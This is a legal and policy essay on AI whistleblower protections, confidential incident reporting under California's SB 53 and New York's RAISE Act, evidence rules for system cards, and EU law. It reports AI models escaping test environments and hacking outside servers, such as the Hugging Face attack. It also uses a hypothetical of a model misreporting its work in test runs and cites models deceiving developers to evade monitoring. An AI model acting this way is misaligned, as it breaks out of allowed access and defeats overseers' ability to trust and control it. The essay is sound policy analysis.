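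In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A 2011 SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The law firm KKC reports in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that it represented anonymous whistleblowers who had broken such agreements or given up their shares to speak.

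The SEC enforces its rule against private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over severance agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not prevent a developer from making its staff promise never to criticise its safety record in public.

SB 53 bars AI developers from entering into contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a report protected by the act or by section 1102.5. The act does not prohibit non-disparagement clauses as far as they cover statements to journalists and the public.

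Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that is legal, and because it applies only to trade-secret law, an employer might still sue for breach of contract.

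### A researcher with an unwelcome result

Suppose a researcher at a publicly traded AI developer in California finds that a model gave false accounts of its work in 40 of 400 test runs, but the system card reports only 12 such runs.

If the researcher tells the state attorney general, section 1102.5 should apply. The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the published figure breaks a law, such as California's ban on misleading advertising, but does not need to show any link to a catastrophe. The trade-secret immunity covers handing over the test records. The protection may not apply if the developer left the test out of the card and said nothing misleading about it, because that may break no law. SB 53 would then help only a covered employee who believed the result revealed a catastrophic danger.

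A researcher who gives the same records to a journalist has almost no protection. SB 53, section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank all omit the press from their lists of recipients, and the trade-secret immunity does not apply. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media, even though a story might lead an agency to act. Boeing had fired the two auditors in that case for talking to a Seattle newspaper about its accounting controls.

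Objecting inside the company is safer. Section 1102.5 covers a report to a superior, even when the superior already knows about the violation, as the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu 2023). In that case, a nightclub owner dismissed a bartender after she complained of unpaid wages. Managers who approved the figure of 12 therefore could not defend themselves by saying that the researcher had told them nothing new. Sarbanes-Oxley also applies if the researcher reasonably believes that the card defrauds investors, but under *Digital Realty* Dodd-Frank does not. The researcher should say why the card might be unlawful, since an objection that its tone is too optimistic probably isn't a protected disclosure.

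The researcher might do no more than write "40 of 400" in an internal report, as the job requires. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", but a finding about how a model behaves is usually not information about a breach of the law. If the developer dismisses the researcher for being too negative before it has published anything false, section 1102.5 may not help. Similarly, Murray's research was his job, and his protected act was telling his supervisor that others wanted to distort it. The researcher has much stronger protection after warning in writing that publishing 12 would mislead people.

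An outside evaluator is the hardest case. Suppose a researcher works for a nonprofit that the developer invited to test its model. Section 1102.5 would probably stop the nonprofit from dismissing the researcher for reporting the developer to the state. Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect the researcher from the nonprofit, because the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the act covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. But the developer, which has a reason to retaliate, is not the researcher's employer. It can stop inviting the nonprofit or withhold access to the next model without breaking any of these laws. It may also have a contractual right to block publication, as Anthropic had over METR's review. The researcher can still take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, whose rule against impeding reports protects any individual.

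### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses that might let somebody steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. For the last category, the worker must reasonably believe that the company has handled the danger badly.

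Workers could go to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. They could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Employers could not make workers waive these rights or require them to settle the dispute in private arbitration.

The bill would not protect a report to a journalist. It would also give outside evaluators little protection, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for the work. A freelance tester whom the developer pays would have a claim against the developer, but an employee of a nonprofit evaluator would have one only against the nonprofit.

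Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over other provisions of the defence bill at the start of December. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold the majority in both chambers, and three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

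### How much wider should protection be?

The case for covering contractors is strong. Developers often use them to look for dangerous behaviour in models, and the expert group whose report SB 53 was meant to implement had recommended protecting them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's narrower coverage, telling San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that developers worried about their trade secrets. But a contractor who tests a model already knows the secrets, and federal trade-secret law already lets contractors reveal them to officials who investigate lawbreaking. Excluding contractors from SB 53 therefore mostly makes them easier to punish, without making the information safer.

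It is less clear whether the law protects employees who report conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face attack. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment, it is unclear whether any law would have protected a warning to the government. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that the law needs a clear rule, because researchers doing new work often disagree about what is risky. Employers do need to know which complaints are protected, and it is easier to tell whether a statute was breached than whether something is dangerous. But federal civil servants have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so judges have experience in distinguishing a real danger from a difference of opinion. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is no clearer in practice than a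 danger standard, since an employee has to guess how many people an unprecedented accident would hurt.

The strongest objections are to protecting disclosures to the press. An official can keep a report confidential, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, but a newspaper story about how a model helps to make a pathogen, or how to get past its safeguards, cannot be withdrawn. But a report to officials may produce no action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Federal law already protects civil servants who go to the press in some circumstances. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off overnight flights during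 a hijacking alert. Congress could give AI workers a similar right as a last resort, when officials have received a report and done nothing, as the EU's whistleblower directive does. The right could exclude technical details that would help an attacker.

The risk of bad-faith claims is a weaker reason for keeping these laws narrow. An employee who invents a danger has no reasonable cause to believe in it, so the law does not protect them. A developer may still have to pay lawyers to prove that, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first. Murray's standard makes such cases harder to dismiss early, because the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the decision to fire them. The developer's best defence is a record of the employee's poor work made before the report.

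## Can incident reports and test results be kept out of court and away from the public?

SB 53 protects some employees who report on their company. Since January 2026, it has also required developers to tell California about "critical safety incidents" involving their models, in reports that the public may not see. New York and Illinois have enacted similar duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

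These laws stop a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request, but an injured person's lawyer can still demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. System cards are already public, and lawyers have begun to quote them.

### What developers must tell the state

An SB 53 report can be very short. It gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's RAISE Act requires the same four items but sets a shorter deadline.

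| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
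| Public-records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
| Officials who may receive copies | The legislature, the governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, and the office must consider telling the attorney general |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

Both states may let developers follow an equally strict federal reporting standard instead, but Davis Polk noted in 2026 that no such standard existed.

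Few incidents qualify. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

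OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, but the state thinks the incident did not meet this definition. The reported harm was to computer systems, not people, so only the deception category could plausibly have applied. The models were taking a hacking test that was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the state could have considered whether they had done so and whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Both questions leave a lot of room for argument. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

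OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. It also fits the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which it said its models had escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. However, a duty to monitor for such conduct would not by itself require developers to report it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

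There are no official incident totals yet, because California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The best-known figures are the 27 public and more than 80 admitted incidents in the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, and most of those may fall below SB 53's threshold. The official summaries may not reveal much either, because only a handful of companies train models this large and almost any detail about an incident could identify the developer.

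### How secret are the reports?

The legislature explained the secrecy by finding that incident reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, an account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the escape. Legislators and the governor may receive copies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may redact them first. But only officials with a specific need to know may see the regular summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models.

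But SB 53 creates no evidentiary privilege, which is a right to withhold information from a court. California's public-records law does not limit what the parties to a lawsuit can demand from each other. The state might resist handing over its copy of an incident report, because California lets public bodies withhold information they received in confidence when secrecy matters more than the needs of the case. That privilege belongs to the state and would not cover the developer's drafts, logs and emails about the same event.

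The act also does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. He may receive these reports and enforces the act.

State attorneys general can also demand documents under their ordinary investigative powers. Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI about a month after the company disclosed the July attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served one in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

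### A developer's own words

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a similar California rule, one side may use the other side's own statement against it, even if the statement seemed harmless when it was made.

A plaintiff could therefore show a jury the invented card's report of 12 false accounts in 400 test runs. The developer would find it harder to rely on "we judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low", because a company's own statement is hearsay when the company offers it as proof. It would normally have to call the people who made the assessment as witnesses, and the plaintiff's lawyer could question them. The developer can insist that the jury see enough of the card to understand the quoted part. It can also ask the judge to exclude a figure that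 would mislead the jury much more than it would help, such as a score from deliberately difficult tests presented as the everyday failure rate.

A plaintiff can use a review by an outside evaluator such as METR to show that the developer had been warned, even though the review is not the developer's own statement. The warning does not have to be correct for this purpose.

Parents used OpenAI's own test results against it in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint compares two scores for GPT-4o, the model he used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but it scored 73.5% in tests with conversations of several turns, which OpenAI reported in the system card for a later model,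 GPT-5. The parents argue that OpenAI built a product for long conversations but checked its safety with isolated questions. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and says Adam broke its terms of use.

The later card reported results from the better testing method, and it gave the parents their evidence. But OpenAI published it four months after Adam's death, so the 73.5% figure does not prove what the company knew when he was using the model. It is better evidence of what a more realistic test would have found.

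California is using OpenAI's publications to argue that the company could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News reports that the state also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. After the attack, OpenAI called it "evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable AI agents" can work around technical controls. The state could present this as an admission that proper safeguards were missing. OpenAI could reply that it was describing a danger common to the industry.

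Many other plaintiffs have reason to read OpenAI's publications closely. Reuters counts more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and eight states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users.

### Repairs and investigations

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. A judge may still admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as rebutting a company's claim that a safer design was impossible.

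California's rule is narrower because it covers negligence and "culpable conduct" but not strict liability, under which a manufacturer is responsible for a defect even if it was careful. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court therefore let the plaintiff show the jury that the maker of an off-road vehicle had replaced an aluminium gearbox housing with an iron one after an accident. The judges doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. That reasoning applies easily to a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users.

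OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by promising stronger controls on its agents and "more isolated" test environments. Those measures are repairs in the ordinary sense, so California's rule should stop plaintiffs from using them to prove negligence. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a public-nuisance claim.

Neither rule clearly protects an investigation that leads to a repair. In 1986 the federal appeals court for several western and plains states held that Rule 407 did not cover a helicopter maker's stress tests after a crash, and most federal courts have taken the same view of post-accident reports. The distinction between tests and repairs could apply even within a single sentence of a system card, such as the one that compares Astra's resistance to hidden instructions with the earlier model's. If such an attack on the earlier model had harmed somebody, Rule 407 might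 keep the improvement out of evidence, but it might not cover the older score, which is a test result.

Companies often try to protect investigations by having lawyers commission them, since documents prepared because of expected litigation have some protection from disclosure. But after a 2019 theft of data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A public incident report would have even less chance of protection.

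These rules can affect what companies write down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators and insurers involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a final report at all. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show how fear of litigation can leave a company without a written record of what it should learn from an incident.

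### The privilege that courts refused

Companies have asked judges to create a broader protection, a privilege for self-critical analysis. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed their own work. He thought doctors would stop criticising each other if plaintiffs could read what they said.

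In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit refused to protect them. Courts that recognised the privilege had required four things:

1. The party claiming the privilege made a critical analysis of itself.
2. The public has a strong interest in keeping such information flowing.
3. Disclosure in lawsuits would reduce the flow.
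4. The party expected the document to stay confidential, and it did.

The judges did not believe that companies would stop routine safety reviews if the reviews could not be kept secret. Companies have good reasons to prevent accidents, including the cost of lawsuits, and they often review safety without expecting secrecy. The court left more room for protecting investigations after an accident, though it later made clear that it had never recognised the privilege. Most other federal courts have refused it. A California appeals court rejected it in 1996 because the state's evidence code leaves it to the legislature to create privileges.

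A published system card would fail the fourth condition. An unpublished study of deception by a developer's models could meet it, but a judge following *Dowling* would ask whether the developer would stop testing without the privilege. The developer probably would not, since it needs the tests to build a product that works, though it might record the results less frankly.

### Protections in other fields

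Legislatures and regulators have protected reports that judges would not. They have chosen quite different things to protect.

**Aviation reports.** NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, first tried to collect them itself but gave the job to NASA because people were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA discovers an accidental violation some other way, it waives the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days and has not been found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection covers workers but not airlines.

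**Accident investigations.** The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It publishes its findings, but federal law forbids using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this ban to its conclusions, including the probable cause, but not to its staff's factual reports. A victim's family can therefore use the facts and hire an expert to draw conclusions from them.

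**Patient safety.** Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can voluntarily send analyses of errors to specialised organisations that study them. Courts generally may not order the disclosure of this material or admit it as evidence. The exceptions include some criminal cases and claims by employees whom a hospital punished for reporting. Sending medical records to these organisations does not make the records confidential. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that a hospital could not use the act to protect incident reports that state law required it to keep. Under a similar law for AI, developers would face the same problem with reports they had to file under SB 53.

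**Medical devices.** Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. The FDA puts the reports in a public database. Under its regulations, filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, but this does not by itself keep the report out of court. Congress gave hospitals more protection by barring private plaintiffs from using a hospital's report in a civil case unless whoever made it knew that it contained false information.

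The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical information about attacks and vulnerabilities with each other or, through set channels, with the government. They are immune from lawsuits over the sharing, and competitors can exchange the information under an antitrust exemption. Public-records laws do not apply to the shared information, and regulators may not use it to act against a company's lawful conduct. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The act expired on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November through temporary spending legislation and later extended it to 30 September 2026.

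A 2022 federal law on attacks against critical infrastructure is closer to SB 53 because it makes reporting compulsory. Companies will have to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Plaintiffs may not obtain the report or documents written solely to prepare it, or use either as evidence. They can still obtain the underlying facts from the company's ordinary records. The duty depends on a regulation that the government failed to finish by its October 2025 deadline.

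Under a rule like the NTSB's, a plaintiff could use the invented system card's count of 12 in 400 but not an official investigator's opinion about why the model misreported its work. The cyber-sharing act might cover a description of how a model broke into another company's servers, but not how often the model misreported its work, because that is not a cyber threat.

### Does protection produce more reports?

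In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes without punishment, and made it an offence to reveal their reports. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for staying silent, so a before-and-after comparison in one organisation cannot separate the effect of immunity from that of the threat of fines.

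NASA's programme has also grown, from about 400 reports a month in its early years to more than 8,000 by 2019, though some of that growth must come from more flying and from online forms. The FAA's early failure is better evidence that it matters who receives the reports, because the FAA had also offered some immunity and workers still preferred to report to NASA.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker. In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient-safety organisation. Of those, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its analysis had helped prevent harm. The survey did not measure how many errors hospitals had reported before the 2005 act, and some hospitals joined because another federal law encouraged it. Some hospitals that did not join were unsure how far the legal protection went.

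The cyber-sharing act shows that legal protection may not be enough to get organizations to share information. A federal inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants in the government's automated sharing system fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of threat indicators shared by 93%. The legal protection did not change during those years. One large contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns.

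These cases moderately support protecting individuals who fear punishment, but give much less support for protecting companies. AI incident reports under SB 53 come from companies, whose lawyers will think about customers, rivals and investors as well as the regulator.

### Proposals for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, recommended an incident reporting system that combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. A summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel describes a possible public registry of AI incidents, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53's sponsors, whose argument the California Legislature reproduced, said that the bill took exactly this combined approach to compulsory and voluntary reporting. It did so for collecting reports, but the legislature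 chose secrecy and yearly summaries over a public registry.

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed compulsory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents, and an independent agency to investigate the serious ones. California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that such an agency would need the power to obtain records. Congress would have to decide separately whether to protect the agency's conclusions from use in damages suits.

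The Trump administration has preferred the cybersecurity model. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could share information about threats to AI security. Leading developers had already agreed in March 2025, through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 act would matter a good deal to them, since chatbot subscribers are suing four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. But the exemption covers only cybersecurity information, so developers would need the separate waiver that Amodei has requested to discuss how fast to train the next model.

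## How does European law treat the same documents?

Developers that sell the same models in Europe must give a regulator more information than any American state requires, but publish rather less. European law also protects some employees who go to the press. It has no fixed test for commercial speech.

Two legal systems overlap in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and people who think a country has broken it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The European Union has 27 members and makes detailed laws for them, such as the AI Act. The EU's charter of rights protects speech in much the same terms as the Convention.

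### One test for all speech

Article 10 of the Convention gives everyone, including companies, a right to freedom of expression, but adds that this freedom carries "duties and responsibilities". A country that restricts speech must meet three conditions. A law must authorise the restriction clearly enough for people to foresee what it forbids. The restriction must serve an aim that Article 10 lists, such as public safety, health or the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate.

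These conditions apply to both advertisements and political speeches, but the Strasbourg judges vary the latitude they give national authorities, which is called the margin of appreciation. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Commercial Speech* explains that the court protects commercial speech, but less strongly than political ideas in the broadest sense. American judges usually have to decide whether a statement is commercial before choosing a test, whereas Strasbourg judges weigh its commercial character along with the other facts.

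In *markt intern Verlag GmbH and Klaus Beermann v. Germany* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights gave Germany a lot of freedom to restrict a publisher's statements about a company. Markt intern published bulletins that defended small shops against large competitors. In November 1975 it told chemists and beauty retailers about a customer who had returned a beauty set to a mail-order firm, Cosmetic Club International, and had not received the promised refund. The firm had said it would investigate at once, but markt intern published anyway and asked readers whether they had had similar experiences. Germany's Federal Court of Justice banned it from repeating the statements, under a law against unfair competition.

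The Strasbourg judges split nine to nine, and the president's casting vote upheld the ban. The court said that a margin of appreciation was "essential in commercial matters", and that a country may sometimes ban even true statements. It reasoned that an accurate account of one incident can give the false impression of a general practice. The firm had refunded 11,870 people that year.

Nine years later, the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite outcome in *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998). Hans Ulrich Hertel, a retired scientist, had tested the blood of eight volunteers over two months, before and after they ate food he and a colleague had prepared in different ways. He concluded that microwaved food caused changes that might indicate the beginning of a cancerous process. A magazine printed the study with the Grim Reaper on its cover. An association of appliance makers won an order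 that barred Hertel from saying microwaved food was dangerous.

The court ruled for Hertel by six votes to three. It held that the margin of appreciation shrinks when a restriction affects someone's participation in a debate of general interest, such as one about public health. Hertel had not chosen the cover, and his own paper said only that the food "might" be harmful. Nobody had shown that the article reduced sales. The majority also thought it unreasonable to allow only generally accepted ideas in a field with so little certainty. Judge Rudolf Bernhardt dissented because he thought Hertel's central claim did not withstand scrutiny and the Swiss courts had reasonable grounds for the ban.

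The Swiss court then narrowed its order. From March 1999, according to the legal research site Lexploria, Hertel could not tell the general public that the dangers were scientifically proved unless he added a caveat. In 2002 the Strasbourg court rejected his complaint about the narrower order.

### Where would a system card fall?

A system card resembles both cases. The danger of advanced AI is at least as much a matter of general interest as the safety of microwave ovens, and a card that admits failures works against the developer's immediate interest in sales. But Hertel was not selling ovens, whereas a developer that reports reassuring results is promoting a product as well as joining a debate. A court might therefore give the state more latitude to regulate how those results are reported.

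Wording would matter too. A country could restrict "Scientists have proved that our model is safe" much more easily than "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low", which is openly a judgment. The court gave Hertel credit for similar caution. The later Swiss order suggests a compromise for disputed claims, in which a country may require a developer to mention the disagreement but may not stop the developer from making the claim.

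*markt intern* poses a greater risk to a developer that writes about a rival. If a developer accurately reported one failure of a competitor's model while the competitor was still investigating, the truth of the report would normally defeat a defamation claim in the United States. A European court could accept that the report was true and still uphold a ban on repeating it.

### What developers must tell the AI Office

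The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. Neither counts as a catastrophe under SB 53.

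A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each new model, it also submits a report with its risk assessments and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

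The same chapter sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

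The five-day category would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California thinks fell outside SB 53. A developer could dispute whether the European rules apply to a model it is only testing.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already released when the duties began. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, kept those dates but postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

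The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. Their preamble says that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory is complying with the law. A developer may still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can disagree.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

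A law that makes developers judge their own risks may be unconstitutional in the United States, but European courts are unlikely to strike it down. In *Philip Morris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a law that required health warnings on 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs and banned some claims on the packs even if they were true. The AI Act intrudes less, because developers give most of their judgments to officials and do not have to show them to customers.

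### What the public sees

The act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Signatories of the code also agree to publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Publishing most of a system card like Astra's is therefore as voluntary in Europe as in California.

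The full model reports and the incident reports stay with the AI Office. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents, but it may refuse to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Despite this secrecy, the AI Office can use an incident report to investigate the company that filed it. When the office investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, built by the same company as the underlying model, the amended act lets it use what it collects only for the purposes of the act. The office must also publish its decisions in those cases, including the company's name and any penalty.

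Because outsiders see so little, a lot depends on the AI Office's ability to review what it receives. Christoph describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones, but a new Product Liability Directive may soon make it easier for injured people to see a developer's records. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product and the injured person does not have to prove fault. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Judges have to limit these orders to what is necessary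 and protect trade secrets, but the directive has no exception for safety tests.

### Employees who go to the press

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member countries to protect people from retaliation when they report certain breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. A provision of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. According to the law firm Kinstellar, the extension took effect on 2 August 2026, although earlier reports could qualify if they concerned matters such as product safety or consumer protection.

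The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The directive also protects contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

People who report a breach must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They may go first to their employer or directly to the authorities. They can also go to the press and keep their protection in any of these situations:

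- They have told the authorities, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- They reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or has little chance of working, perhaps because an official is colluding with the company.

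The researcher who knows that the true count of false accounts was 40, not the published 12, would have almost no protection in the United States after telling a journalist. In an EU country the same researcher could be protected, but would have to identify a breach of EU law, such as a misleading report to the AI Office or a deceptive claim to consumers. Because the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, an employee who thinks that a model is dangerously short of safeguards can often describe the danger as a breach.

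The Convention may protect a disclosure even when it reveals no lawbreaking. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Strasbourg court ruled for an employee of the accountancy firm PwC whom Luxembourg's courts had fined €1,000 for giving a journalist clients' confidential tax returns. The judges accepted that disclosing lawful conduct can deserve protection when the conduct is a matter of public debate, and that the public interest in the disclosure can outweigh the harm to the employer.

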